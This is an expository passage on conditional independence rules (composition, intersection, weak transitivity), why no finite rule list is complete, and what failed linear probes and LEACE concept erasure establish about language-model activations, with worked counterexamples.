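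Partial information decomposition, a more recent framework, splits the joint information about a label into parts unique to X or to Y, a redundant part and a synergistic part. As *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (2026) explains, redundant information is present in both sources, while synergistic information is available only from the two together. The interaction information is the redundant part minus the synergistic part. When the premises of composition hold, the unique and redundant parts are zero, so all the information the pair carries about the label is synergistic. *Interpreting Reasoning of Large Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition* (2026) includes an example that works like encryption, in which one source holds a bit of the target scrambled with a random bit and the other holds the random bit, so neither source alone gives any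 information about the target bit.

A stronger condition applies to variables that tend to rise together. Fallat, Lauritzen and colleagues (2015), in *Total positivity in Markov structures*, study a form of positive dependence called MTP₂, short for multivariate total positivity of order two. Take any two settings u and v of all the variables, and form a new setting from the smaller value in each position and another from the larger value. MTP₂ requires that

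p(u) p(v) ≤ p(smaller values) p(larger values).

With the variables in the order (Z, X, Y), exclusive-or gives the settings (0, 1, 1) and (1, 0, 1) a probability of ¼ each. Taking the smaller value in each position gives (0, 0, 1), and taking the larger gives (1, 1, 1). Both of these settings have probability zero, so the inequality fails, since it would require 1/16 ≤ 0.

Fallat and colleagues prove that, for MTP₂ variables, conditioning on more variables never makes independent variables dependent. Composition follows because if X ⊥ Y and Z ⊥ Y, then Z ⊥ Y | X, and contraction gives (X, Z) ⊥ Y. Zero covariance also implies independence for these variables, as it does for jointly Gaussian ones. If a label and a set of activations were jointly MTP₂, checking each coordinate's covariance with the label would therefore detect any dependence between the label and the full set of coordinates.

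The condition is plausible when a single hidden cause pushes every variable in the same direction, but it is otherwise hard to satisfy. Fallat and colleagues drew 100,000 random distributions of three bits and 100,000 of four bits, and found that 2,195 of the three-bit distributions were MTP₂ and none of the four-bit ones were. The share rises when the variables also satisfy some conditional independences, and some medical data sets fit the condition. But a layer with thousands of coordinates, many of which suppress one another, is unlikely to satisfy it, even if a researcher can first reverse the sign of any coordinate.

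### Intersection and copies of the same information

Intersection can fail for discrete variables when some are exact copies of others, just as it can for Gaussian variables with a singular covariance matrix. If Z is a fair bit and X and Y are both copies of it, neither copy adds information about Z once the other is known, yet either one alone determines Z. Fallat and colleagues use this distribution to show that even MTP₂ variables can violate intersection. The interaction information of X, Y and Z is +1 bit, and all of the information that X and Y carry about Z is redundant.

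Unlike composition, intersection fails only when some combinations of values are impossible. Boege used Macaulay2 to decompose the equations for three bits and found two pieces that contain violations, one where X and Y are always equal and one where they are always opposite. Each piece allows four combinations, and almost every choice of their probabilities breaks the rule. An exception is when all four probabilities are ¼, because X and Y still determine each other but neither is related to the label.

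Intersection therefore holds if every combination of values has positive probability. Most textbooks give this positivity condition, which extends to continuous variables with a strictly positive density. The Gács–Körner criterion is weaker but still sufficient, and it involves only X and Y. It uses a graph with a dot for each value of X and each value of Y, and a line between an X dot and a Y dot if those values can occur together. If the graph is connected, meaning that the lines give a path between any two dots, intersection holds for every label.

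To prove this, suppose that x and y can occur together. The probability that Z = 1 given both values equals its probability given y alone, because Z ⊥ X | Y, and its probability given x alone, because Z ⊥ Y | X. The dots for x and y, which are joined by a line, therefore give the same prediction, and so do all the dots along any path. If the graph is connected, every value of X and Y gives the same prediction, so neither variable carries information about Z.

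For example, let X and Y each be low, medium or high, and never more than one level apart. Low and high never occur together, so the positivity condition fails, but the graph is connected through medium, so intersection holds. Now let X and Y each have two values that occur only in English text and two that occur only in French text, and vary independently within a language. Neither variable determines the other, but the graph has two separate parts, one for each language. If the label is "in French", X and Y are each redundant given the other, yet either one alone fully determines the label.

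*The binomial ideal of the intersection axiom for conditional probabilities* (Fink, 2009) works out the decomposition for variables with any finite number of values. Kahle and colleagues translate Fink's result back into probability. Whenever the premises of intersection hold, some third variable B can be computed from X alone and also from Y alone, and Z ⊥ (X, Y) | B. In the example, B is the language. For continuous variables, *On the Intersection Property of Conditional Independence* (2014) gives conditions for intersection when a density exists. Fallat and colleagues explain that if the density is continuous, the rule holds exactly when lines parallel to the axes can connect all the separate regions of possible values.

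This shows what can still be concluded without intersection. If two components are each redundant given the other, everything they reveal about the label comes from information they share. A researcher can test whether that shared information reveals anything by probing either component alone. If that component is uninformative, contraction implies that the pair is too, because the other component adds nothing to it. As with composition, none of these papers applies this result to probes.

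In practice, positivity offers less protection than the theorem might suggest. Suppose that X and Y are noisy copies of a fair bit Z, each wrong 1 per cent of the time, with independent errors. Every combination of values then has positive probability. Each copy alone predicts Z with 99 per cent accuracy. The best rule that uses both does no better, since it can only guess when they disagree, so each copy is exactly redundant given the other if we measure by accuracy. The second copy does add 0.06 bits of information about Z to the 0.92 bits that the first provides, so the premises of intersection are not quite true and the example does not contradict the theorem. But a researcher with a small test set could easily miss a gain of that size.

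Some evidence suggests that both kinds of sharing occur in language models. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) reports measurements of pairs of attention heads, the components of a transformer that move information between tokens. Synergy was strongest in the middle layers, while redundancy dominated in the early and late ones. Randomly initialised networks did not have the synergistic middle layers. Removing synergistic heads damaged performance on complex tasks more than removing redundant heads did. These measurements cover what pairs of heads share in general, so they make it plausible that both rules fail but don't show either rule failing for a particular concept.

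### Why layers of a network violate positivity

Let X be all the activation vectors at an early layer of a language model and Y all those at a later layer. The model computes Y from X, so each value of X can occur with only one value of Y, and almost all combinations of the two are impossible. So any label Z is independent of Y given X (Z ⊥ Y | X).

The reverse independence almost always holds too, because later layers almost never discard information about the prompt. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove this for standard decoder-only transformers (the usual design for text-generating models) in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*. If training starts from random weights and runs for any finite number of steps, then with probability one, different prompts produce different activation vectors at the last token. The proof uses the smoothness of the network's functions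 to show that two prompts can produce the same vector only for an extremely thin set of weights, and that gradient descent does not move the weights into that set.

The experiments are consistent with the theorem. Nikolaou and colleagues compared about 5 billion pairs of prompts, drawn from a set of 100,000, and found no collisions in any model or layer they tested. They also built an algorithm that recovers a prompt from the activations at a single layer. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, it reconstructed every token from the activations of GPT-2 Small.

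Each layer therefore determines the prompt, and the prompt determines every other layer, so both premises of intersection hold for any two layers and any label. If the rule applied, every concept would be absent from every layer. It does not apply because each prompt forms a separate component of the Gács–Körner graph, which makes the shared variable B the prompt itself. This inference combines the two results, and again neither source draws it.

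Mutual information is too permissive a measure here because it counts tiny differences between representations as much as large ones. In the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the closest two of the 100,000 prompts were only 0.001 apart. In *Conditional probing*, Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) point out that a code assigning a unique whole number to each sentence has the same mutual information with any property as a language model's representation does. They instead measure usable information, which counts only what a chosen family of probes, such as linear ones, can extract.

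Conditional probing measures what a representation adds to a baseline. One probe receives the baseline alone, another receives the baseline together with the representation, and the difference between their scores is the gain. Subtracting the baseline's score from the score of the representation alone would penalise the representation for lacking what the baseline already has. On ELMo, this simple subtraction gave a gain of 0.20 bits about parts of speech for the first contextual layer and 0.16 for the second. Conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20, so about half of the apparent decline between the layers came from information already in the word embeddings.

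A gain near zero shows that a layer is redundant given the baseline, for that family of probes, but the layer may still encode the concept. The same is true when two layers each have a gain near zero over the other, so determining whether they encode the concept also requires each layer's score on its own.

A probe's gain over a baseline also depends on the largest gain available. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, trained small transformers to estimate an overall effect from the results of several studies. He probed them for the studies' combined precision, which depends partly on a hidden quantity that the models had to infer. When the test data changed, the gain of a linear probe over a baseline of simple inputs fell from 0.58 to 0.31 in R². The largest gain available from the full input also fell, from 0.62 to 0.33, and the probe still achieved about 95 per cent of it, so the smaller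 gain does not by itself show that the representation was worse.

### Word embeddings and linear prediction

Composition and intersection also apply to relations that involve no probabilities. Jiang, Aragam and Veitch (2023), in *Uncovering Meanings of Embeddings via Partial Orthogonality*, use them to study embeddings, the vectors a model uses to represent words. They wanted to capture the intuition that "eggplant" and "tomato" are related only because both are vegetables. Two vectors are partially orthogonal given a set of other vectors if they are at right angles after each has had its component in the span of that set (all weighted sums of the set's members) removed.

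Partial orthogonality satisfies the semigraphoid rules, with vectors in place of variables, and always satisfies composition. If a vector's residual, after projecting out the conditioning vectors, is orthogonal to the residuals of two others, it is orthogonal to every weighted sum of them. Intersection holds when the vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the rest. But the embeddings of a whole vocabulary can't be linearly independent, because there are many more words than dimensions.

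Five vectors in a plane show how the intersection rule can fail. One is the target, and the other four form two pairs, each made of two non-parallel vectors. Each pair spans the plane, so removing the span of either pair leaves nothing of the target. The target is therefore partially orthogonal to each pair given the other, whatever angles it makes with them. The intersection rule would then imply that the target is orthogonal to all four vectors, which is impossible unless the target is zero.

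As a result, several minimal sets of words may each account for everything a word shares with the rest of the vocabulary. Jiang and colleagues prove that all such sets account for the same part of the word's vector. If the word's vector is a weighted sum of other words' vectors, that part is the entire vector. Accounting for everything shared is a strict requirement, so in practice they looked for small sets that make the remaining similarity to other words zero on average.

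They tested the idea on 49,815 words embedded by CLIP, a model trained on images and captions. Removing the direction of a category word, such as "vegetable", reduced the similarity between words in that category more than between words in other categories. Removing "food" also reduced the similarity between beverages, perhaps because the word can cover drinks too. When the algorithm could choose from ten candidate words, the average remaining similarity was 0.008, compared with 0.345 when it had only one. The relation seems to capture something about meaning, but there may be more than one correct list of words that explain "eggplant".

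Jiang and colleagues note that replacing the vectors with random variables turns partial orthogonality into zero partial correlation, so the two rules can be applied to linear probes. Composition holds for linear prediction under any distribution. If the label has zero covariance with each coordinate of twelve components, it has zero covariance with every weighted sum of those coordinates, so a linear probe trained on all twelve components with enough data will do no better than a constant guess. Intersection holds for linear prediction whenever the covariance matrix of all the coordinates is invertible, by the same calculation as in the Gaussian case. Without the Gaussian assumption, though, zero covariance does not guarantee independence. With exclusive-or, the label has zero covariance with each input, but the inputs together provide one full bit of information about it.

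## Conditioning on a third variable, and why no finite list of rules is complete

Researchers often check a probe result against a second label. Suppose a neuron carries no information about whether a film review contains an exclamation mark (Z), both across all reviews and among reviews with the same verdict (W). By weak transitivity, W must then be independent of the neuron or of Z. A researcher who already knows that exclamation marks go with certain verdicts can therefore conclude that the neuron carries no information about the verdict, without training a probe for it. This rule holds for single coordinates under the Gaussian assumption. For discrete variables, whether it holds depends on how many values W can take.

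### A third variable with two values

Kahle and colleagues state weak transitivity for three jointly normal variables and for three binary ones. In the binary case, E is 1 when the neuron is on and 0 when it is off. They used Macaulay2 to split the solution set of the two premises, E ⊥ Z and E ⊥ Z | W, into two pieces. E is independent of the pair (Z, W) on one piece, and Z is independent of the pair (E, W) on the other.

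A short calculation gives the same result. Since E ⊥ Z | W, the label Z can affect the probability of E = 1 only by changing the probabilities of the two values of W. Therefore

P(E=1 | Z=1) − P(E=1 | Z=0) = [P(E=1 | W=1) − P(E=1 | W=0)] × [P(W=1 | Z=1) − P(W=1 | Z=0)].

The left side is zero because E ⊥ Z, so one of the factors on the right must be zero. If it is the first, then E ⊥ W. If it is the second, then Z ⊥ W.

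Only W has to be binary for the calculation to work. "E = 1" could be any event involving a whole activation vector, and Z could have any number of values. When W is binary, weak transitivity therefore holds for thousands of coordinates at once, whatever their distribution. This also matters for the theorem on task-conditional erasure.

The product on the right also shows why the rule needs a lot of data. If each factor is 0.2, which is a noticeable dependence, the difference on the left is only 0.04. When the probabilities are near one half, a difference of that size reaches two standard errors only with about 1,250 examples of each class. With fewer examples, a researcher could easily accept E ⊥ Z and wrongly conclude that one of the other two dependences is absent.

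### A third variable with three values

Kahle and colleagues ask whether some variant of the rule exists for discrete variables with more than two values. The rule itself fails with four values, because a four-valued label can encode two unrelated bits. Suppose W records both a review's language and its verdict, and the two are independent. If the neuron responds only to the language and exclamation marks depend only on the verdict, then E ⊥ Z holds both overall and given W, yet W is related to both E and Z.

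Three values are enough for a counterexample. The one here is a new calculation, not from the literature. The verdict W is bad, mixed or good, and E ⊥ Z | W, so the neuron's chance of being on depends only on the verdict.

| | Bad | Mixed | Good |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(W given Z = 1) | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| P(W given Z = 0) | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| P(E = 1 given W) | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 |

For reviews with an exclamation mark, the neuron is on with probability

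0.4 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.08 + 0.10 + 0.32 = 0.5.

For reviews without one, the probability is

0.3 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.06 + 0.20 + 0.24 = 0.5.

So E ⊥ Z holds both unconditionally and given W. But W depends on Z, since the first two rows of the table differ, and E depends on W, since the last row is not constant. If half of the reviews have an exclamation mark, the probabilities of bad, mixed and good verdicts are 0.14, 0.30 and 0.56 when the neuron is on, and 0.56, 0.30 and 0.14 when it is off. A researcher who relied on weak transitivity would wrongly conclude that this neuron is independent of the verdict, even though it separates good reviews from bad ones with 80 per cent accuracy.

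The rule fails because exclamation marks track how extreme the verdict is, while the neuron tracks how favourable it is. These two properties can be unrelated when the verdict has three possible values. A two-valued verdict can vary in only one way, so two variables that both depend on it, and are otherwise unrelated, must also depend on each other.

Merging two of the verdicts can change whether the researcher's inference is valid. If she records only whether a review is good, then among the reviews that are not good, the neuron is on for 30 per cent of those with an exclamation mark and 37 per cent of those without. E and Z are dependent given this coarser label, so the rule does not apply. If she records only whether a review is mixed, both premises hold, and she can correctly conclude that the neuron is independent of this yes/no label. But that conclusion does not extend to the full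 verdict.

The counterexample requires an exact coincidence, because the middle entry of the last row must lie halfway between the other two. If that entry were 0.6, the neuron would be on for 52 per cent of the reviews with an exclamation mark and 54 per cent of those without. But a researcher would need about 5,000 reviews of each kind before that gap reached two standard errors, so with fewer she would still tend to accept the premises.

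The two-valued case rarely helps much when the conditioning variable is an activation rather than a label, because an activation coordinate usually takes many values, even if the labels on either side of it are binary.

### Why a finite list cannot be complete

Weak transitivity, composition and intersection all raise the implication problem, which is to determine whether a given set of conditional independences implies another one for every distribution in some family. The answer depends on the family. Boege (2020), in *Gaussoids are two-antecedental approximations of Gaussian conditional independence structures*, notes that binary variables may satisfy more rules than discrete variables in general, and that Gaussian variables may satisfy different rules from both.

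Judea Pearl and Azaria Paz conjectured in the 1980s that, for discrete variables, every valid implication between conditional independence statements follows from the semigraphoid rules, which hold for every distribution. Milan Studený refuted the conjecture in 1992 with an infinite family of valid rules that no finite list implies. The rules in this family involve more and more variables and premises.

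Sullivant (2007), in *Gaussian Conditional Independence Relations Have No Finite Complete Characterization*, proved the corresponding result for jointly normal variables with an invertible covariance matrix. The proof uses statements arranged in a cycle. For four variables, the premises are

X₁ ⊥ X₂ | X₃, X₂ ⊥ X₃ | X₄, X₃ ⊥ X₄ | X₁ and X₄ ⊥ X₁ | X₂,

and the conclusions are the same statements without the conditioning:

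X₁ ⊥ X₂, X₂ ⊥ X₃, X₃ ⊥ X₄ and X₄ ⊥ X₁.

Sullivant decomposes the solution set of the equations, but for this case substitution is enough. Write r₁₂ for the correlation of X₁ and X₂, and so on. The premises say that

r₁₂ = r₁₃ r₂₃, r₂₃ = r₂₄ r₃₄, r₃₄ = r₁₃ r₁₄ and r₁₄ = r₂₄ r₁₂.

Substituting each equation into the one before it gives r₁₂ = r₁₃² r₂₄² r₁₂. Since the covariance matrix is invertible, r₁₃ and r₂₄ lie strictly between −1 and 1, so r₁₂ must be zero. The last equation then makes r₁₄ zero, the third makes r₃₄ zero, and the second makes r₂₃ zero.

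All four premises are necessary. Sullivant gives a recipe for correlations that satisfy every premise except X₃ ⊥ X₄ | X₁. One example is r₁₃ = r₂₄ = r₃₄ = 0.2, r₂₃ = 0.04, r₁₂ = 0.008 and r₁₄ = 0.0016. None of these is zero, so all four conclusions fail.

The same pattern holds for a cycle of any length n ≥ 4, and each conclusion requires all n premises. Any finite list of rules has a maximum number of premises per rule, and a long enough cycle exceeds it. Sullivant concludes that no finite list can produce the whole family.

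The cyclic rule can fail for discrete variables. If all four are copies of one fair coin, each premise holds, because the conditioning variable already determines the other two, but every conclusion is false. If every combination of values has positive probability, however, the rule holds for any number of values. Sullivant does not discuss this case, but mutual information gives a proof. The premise X₁ ⊥ X₂ | X₃ implies that X₂ shares at least as much information with X₃ as with X₁, so I(X₁; X₂) ≤ I(X₂; X₃). The other premises continue the chain:

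I(X₁; X₂) ≤ I(X₂; X₃) ≤ I(X₃; X₄) ≤ I(X₄; X₁) ≤ I(X₁; X₂).

The chain begins and ends with the same term, so all its terms are equal. X₁ adds nothing about X₂ once X₃ is known, and because I(X₁; X₂) = I(X₂; X₃), X₃ also adds nothing about X₂ once X₁ is known. The intersection property, which holds under positivity, then implies that X₂ is independent of both, so every term in the chain is zero. The proof also covers the shared-covariance Gaussian model when one of the four variables is a yes/no label, as long as the covariance matrix is invertible.

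Sullivant left open whether binary variables, which obey extra rules such as weak transitivity, have a complete finite list of rules. Šimeček (2006), in *Classes of Gaussian, Discrete and Binary Representable Independence Models Have No Finite Characterization*, showed that they do not. Specifically, no finite set of forbidden minors is enough to characterize the patterns of independence that binary variables can have. A minor is the smaller pattern that remains after ignoring some variables and conditioning on others.

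### What the gaussoid rules cover

Four rules cover many cases for jointly normal variables with an invertible covariance matrix. In the table, A, B and C are single variables, and L is any set of other variables, possibly empty.

| Rule | Premises | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Semigraphoid rule | A ⊥ B given L, and A ⊥ C given B and L | A ⊥ C given L, and A ⊥ B given C and L |
| Intersection | A ⊥ B given C and L, and A ⊥ C given B and L | A ⊥ B given L, and A ⊥ C given L |
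| Composition | A ⊥ B given L, and A ⊥ C given L | A ⊥ B given C and L, and A ⊥ C given B and L |
| Weak transitivity | A ⊥ B given L, and A ⊥ B given C and L | A ⊥ C given L, or B ⊥ C given L |

A gaussoid is a set of independence statements that obeys all four rules. Every jointly normal distribution with an invertible covariance matrix produces one, but some gaussoids do not come from any such distribution.

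For three variables, the rules are complete. Six independence statements are possible, three without conditioning and three with it, which gives 64 possible sets of statements. *The Geometry of Gaussoids* (2017) reports that 11 of these sets are gaussoids and matches each one with a covariance matrix. One gaussoid contains no statements, six contain a single statement, three make one variable independent of the other two together, and one contains all six statements.

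For larger numbers of variables, Boege (2020) proves that the rules are complete for implications with at most two premises. For any two statements, Boege takes each smallest gaussoid that contains them and constructs a normal distribution with exactly the independences in that gaussoid. So if the four rules do not yield a proposed conclusion, one of these distributions is a counterexample. Its covariance matrix can be arbitrarily close to the identity matrix, so assuming weak correlations does not make any further two-premise rules valid.

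Studený proved the discrete counterpart in 1994, showing that the semigraphoid rules imply every two-premise rule that holds for all discrete distributions. Researchers who use probes often draw a conclusion from just two results. If they assume only that the variables are discrete, the inference is valid exactly when it follows from the semigraphoid rules. If the conclusion is an "or" statement, at least one of the alternatives must follow by itself. Otherwise, each alternative has a counterexample, and placing the two side by side, as with the language and the verdict, gives a counterexample to both.

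With three premises, new Gaussian rules appear. In *Algebra in probabilistic reasoning*, Boege reports five further rules for four variables, not counting versions that differ only in the variables' names. One of them is

A ⊥ B | C, A ⊥ C | D and A ⊥ D | B together imply A ⊥ B.

*Smoothness of Gaussian conditional independence models* (2009) gives a complete list of rules for four normal variables, consisting of the gaussoid rules and five more implications. For five variables, the problem was still wide open in 2022, with 254,826 candidate gaussoids to check (Boege, 2022). František Matúš found all the possible patterns for four discrete variables, which took an enormous effort according to *Contribution of František Matúš to the Research on Conditional Independence* (Studený, 2020).

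For any fixed number of variables, a complete finite list of rules exists in principle, because there are only finitely many possible implications. The results of Studený and Sullivant mean that no single finite list works for every number of variables.

### Discrete variables with no limit on their values

Li (2022), in *Undecidability of Network Coding, Conditional Information Inequalities, and Conditional Independence Implication*, proved that no algorithm can correctly check every proposed implication about discrete variables when the implications may involve any number of variables. Such an algorithm would make an infinite set of rules less of a problem.

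The proof expresses algebra through independence statements. It starts with three pairwise independent variables, any two of which determine the third, such as two fair bits and their exclusive-or. Li uses the fact that such variables must have the same number of values and that each must be uniformly distributed. If seven variables are linked in a suitable pattern of these triples, then after relabelling, one must be the sum of two others, another the sum of three, and so on, in some finite system of addition.

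Li uses this addition to encode the word problem for finite monoids. A monoid is a set with an associative way of combining its elements and an element that leaves the others unchanged when combined with them. The word problem asks whether some equations between strings of symbols imply another equation in every finite monoid. An algorithm for the implication problem would also solve this word problem, which no algorithm can do, so no algorithm solves the implication problem either.

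Kühne and Yashfe (2022), in *On entropic and almost multilinear representability of matroids*, reach the same result independently, starting from a word problem for finite groups. They connect it to secret sharing, in which authorised sets of people can recover a secret from their shares and all other sets learn nothing about it. In an ideal scheme, each share is the same size as the secret. They prove that no algorithm can decide whether an ideal scheme exists for any given choice of authorised sets.

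This has a close analogue in probing, although they do not mention it. The label corresponds to the secret, and the components of a layer correspond to the shares. A researcher might specify which groups of components determine the label and which carry no information about it. If every component must have the same entropy as the label, no general procedure can determine whether a distribution with this pattern exists.

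A computer can look for a counterexample to an implication among variables with at most two values, then at most three, and so on. Makowski (2024), in *On the Complexity of the Conditional Independence Implication Problem With Bounded Cardinalities*, points out that this search eventually refutes every false implication. If the implication is true, the search never ends. So no program can list all the valid implications and no others, even if it runs forever, because running it alongside the search would decide whether any given implication is true.

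It also follows that no computable formula can bound the number of values a counterexample might need, since a computer could then decide whether any implication is true by checking every size up to that bound. Weak transitivity fails as soon as the third variable has three values, but some other false implications fail only at much larger sizes.

### Bounded variables and Gaussians

The implication problem is decidable if every variable has a fixed maximum number of values. Niepert (2009), in *Logical Inference Algorithms and Matrix Representations for Probabilistic Conditional Independence*, treats the probability of each combination of values as an unknown real number, so the premises and the conclusion become polynomial equations. An algorithm by Alfred Tarski can determine whether any non-negative numbers that sum to one satisfy all the premises' equations but violate at least one of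 the conclusion's. If none do, the implication is valid.

Limiting the number of values makes the implication problem decidable only if the limit applies to every variable. Li (2021) proves in *The Undecidability of Conditional Affine Information Inequalities and Conditional Independence Implication* that the problem is undecidable when one variable must be binary and the others are unrestricted. A yes/no concept label therefore does not make the general problem decidable if the activations can take any finite number of values.

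A computer stores activations with limited precision, so they do have a maximum number of values. A 16-bit coordinate has at most 65,536. But Niepert's encoding would need about 8.6 billion unknowns for just two such coordinates and a yes/no label, and Niepert describes the method as infeasible even for small problems. Makowski proves that the problem is co-NEXPTIME-hard even when every variable is binary, so any algorithm that handles all cases must take exponential time on some of them.

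The Gaussian problem is decidable too, because it also reduces to polynomial equations and inequalities, this time in the entries of the covariance matrix. Boege explains that every valid Gaussian rule has an algebraic proof that a computer can check by multiplying out polynomials, and that every invalid one has an exact counterexample. Finding the proof or counterexample can still be very hard, because in the worst case, deciding whether a rule is valid is as hard as deciding whether an arbitrary system of polynomial equations and inequalities has no real solution.

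A finite list of rules does suffice for discrete variables when all the premises and conclusions are unconditional, as Studený (2020) recounts. This covers a researcher who has only separate null results and wants to know which other groups of components they rule out. Whether the premises imply a conclusion is also decidable when each statement mentions every variable, as the premises of the intersection rule do when the only variables are a label and two components.

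Bayesian networks, which are diagrams whose arrows encode a set of conditional independences, are another manageable case. For a single diagram, an algorithm called d-separation quickly determines whether any given independence follows. But a researcher might have two diagrams over the same variables, one showing how labels and activations are related in her data and the other showing how the model computes the activations. Li (2024) proves in *A Pair of Bayesian Network Structures has Undecidable Conditional Independencies* that no algorithm can determine in general which independences follow from two diagrams together.

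### Checking a particular inference

Despite these results, a researcher may still be able to prove or refute the particular inference she wants to use. Proving the cyclic rule took only a chain of inequalities, proving weak transitivity with a binary W took one line of algebra, and the counterexample to the three-valued version took nine numbers. But no general checklist is certain to settle the next inference as well.

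Software can help with individual cases. Niepert combines a quick test that refutes many false implications with another that proves many true ones by linear programming. The refuting test can handle several hundred variables. It compares collections of subsets of the variables, which is equivalent to trying counterexamples in which some variables are copies of one fair coin and the rest never change.

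Copies of one coin violate both intersection and the cyclic rule, so this test refutes both. It does not refute composition, because the premises of composition fail whenever the label is a copy of either component. Niepert's linear programme cannot prove composition either, because the rule is false, as exclusive-or shows with only three bits. A researcher who used only these two tests therefore could not determine whether composition holds.

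## What a failed probe and a linear eraser establish

When a linear probe fails even with unlimited data, every class has the same mean activation. This holds for any distribution, but the failure establishes nothing more. A linear eraser edits the activations until the class means are equal, so any information about the class that could be present when a probe fails could also remain after erasure.

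### Why failure means equal averages

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, prove that the following statements about activations x and a class label Z are equivalent:

- No linear predictor of Z beats the best constant guess under any convex loss.
- Every class has the same mean activation.
- Every coordinate of x has zero covariance with Z.

A loss is convex if the penalty for the average of two predictions is never more than the average of their penalties. Cross-entropy and squared error are convex. The first statement is the definition of linear guardedness.

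Suppose all classes have the same mean. Because the penalty is convex, any linear predictor's average penalty within a class is at least the penalty for its average prediction there. That average prediction equals its prediction at the class mean, since the predictor is linear. All classes share that mean, so always making that one prediction does at least as well.

To prove the converse for a yes/no label Z and cross-entropy, we start from the best constant guess, where the probe's weights are zero. There, the gradient of the average penalty with respect to the weights is −Cov(x, Z). If some coordinate of x has a nonzero covariance with Z, a small weight on it with the same sign as the covariance lowers the penalty, so a linear probe can beat the constant guess. The covariance equals π(1 − π)(μ₁ − μ₀), where π is the proportion of inputs with Z = 1, so it is zero exactly when the two class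 means are equal.

None of these steps assumes a Gaussian distribution. The assumption enters when a researcher concludes that the concept is absent. That conclusion follows under the shared-covariance model, but in general, classes with equal means can differ in every other respect.

### A concept stored in the spread

Suppose one coordinate is normal with mean 0 in both classes, but its standard deviation is 1 when Z = 0 and 2 when Z = 1. If the classes are equally common, a logistic probe with enough data gives the coordinate a weight of zero and guesses 50 per cent for every input. The true log-odds of Z = 1 are

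(3/8)x² − ln 2,

which is positive when |x| is above 1.36. A threshold there is right for 83 per cent of the inputs with Z = 0 and 50 per cent of those with Z = 1, or 66 per cent overall. No other rule does better.

As with exclusive-or, a linear rule can beat chance even though cross-entropy training never produces it, because accuracy is not a convex loss. For example, guessing Z = 1 whenever x itself exceeds 1.36 is right 58 per cent of the time.

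A degree-2 probe, which also receives x², would succeed because the average of x² is 1 in one class and 4 in the other. *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features* (Quirke and Belrose, 2025) extends the equivalence to polynomial probes. A probe of degree N cannot beat a constant guess if and only if the classes have the same average for every product of up to N coordinates.

The quadratic eraser QLEACE equalises both means and covariances by applying a different transformation to each class. In the example, it would multiply x by 1.5 when Z = 0 and by 0.75 when Z = 1. Both classes would then have the same normal distribution, with standard deviation 1.5, so x would carry no information about Z.

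When data are not normally distributed, the method can add information about the label because it treats each class differently. Quirke and Belrose trained modern image classifiers on pictures edited this way. The loss stayed high for about 16 passes through the data, then fell sharply and ended below the loss of the same classifiers on unedited pictures.

### Erasing with the smallest edit

Many transformations equalise the class means, including one that sets every activation to zero. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the linear map (plus a constant shift) that does so with the smallest average squared change to the activations. Its formula is

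r(x) = x − C^(1/2) P C^(−1/2) (x − E[x]),

where C is the covariance matrix of x over all inputs, and P is a projection defined in step 2.

1. Whitening. Subtracting the mean and multiplying by C^(−1/2) makes the coordinates uncorrelated, with variance 1 in every direction.
2. Projection. P picks out the part of the whitened vector that lies along its covariance with the label. For a yes/no label this is a single direction.
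3. Unwhitening. Multiplying by C^(1/2) converts that part back to the original coordinates, and the eraser subtracts it from x.

In the two-coordinate example from the Gaussian section, both coordinates have variance 1 and correlation 0.8 within each class, and only the first shifts with the label, by 1. With balanced classes, LEACE replaces the first coordinate with its best linear prediction from the second, which is 0.8 times the second plus a constant. The average squared change is 0.61. Setting the first coordinate to its overall mean would also equalise the class means, but the average squared change would be 1.25. The shared-covariance model holds in this example, so LEACE removes the concept completely.

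A common steering method suppresses a behaviour by subtracting each activation's component along the difference between two class means. *MidSteer* (Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues, 2026) proves that this is the same as LEACE if the activations are already centred and whitened. On raw activations, the two generally differ.

Belrose and colleagues first tested LEACE on the language model BERT, using its activations for short biographies. After they erased gender from the activations, logistic regression could predict it no better than chance, while accuracy at predicting profession fell only from 79.3 to 77.3 per cent.

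Concept scrubbing tests whether a model depends on a concept by erasing it at every layer. It fits an eraser at the first layer, passes the edited activations on, fits another at the next layer, and continues to the end. The order matters because each edit changes what the later layers receive. Scrubbing part-of-speech information from LLaMA-7B raised its prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while erasing the same number of random directions left it at 0.69. An older eraser that ignores correlations between coordinates raised it to 3.24, but much of that larger effect probably came from damage to other information.

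The choice of eraser can also change the layer where a concept seems to matter most. To erase part of speech from BERT, LEACE removed 17 dimensions at a time and had its largest effect at layer 11. An iterative method removed 360 dimensions but left part of speech partly predictable, and it had its largest effect at layer 6.

### What a later classifier can leak

*Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) shows that when another linear classifier is trained on erased activations, whether its predictions can reveal the erased concept depends on how many classes it can predict. Engineers often train such classifiers and assume that their predictions cannot reveal the concept.

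Suppose the concept's two groups are equally common and no linear classifier predicts the group with accuracy more than ε above 50 per cent. Then the rate at which any linear yes/no classifier answers "yes" differs between the groups by at most 2ε. If the rates differed by more, the classifier's answers would predict the group with accuracy above that limit.

The bound is based on accuracy, and a logistic probe at chance does not guarantee that ε is zero. In the example with unequal spreads, x exceeds 1.36 for 25 per cent of one class and 9 per cent of the other, so a classifier with its threshold there does better than chance. Ravfogel and colleagues also prove a version based on cross-entropy, but that version restricts the classifiers to two possible output probabilities, which rules out this case.

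A classifier with more than two possible answers can recover the concept completely. For example, four clusters of points might sit one in each quarter of a plane, with diagonally opposite clusters sharing a label, like the stone colours in the Othello example. A linear probe for the label finds nothing, but a four-way classifier can identify a point's quarter, which determines its label. Each of the classifier's four scores is linear in x, but choosing the highest score is a nonlinear step.

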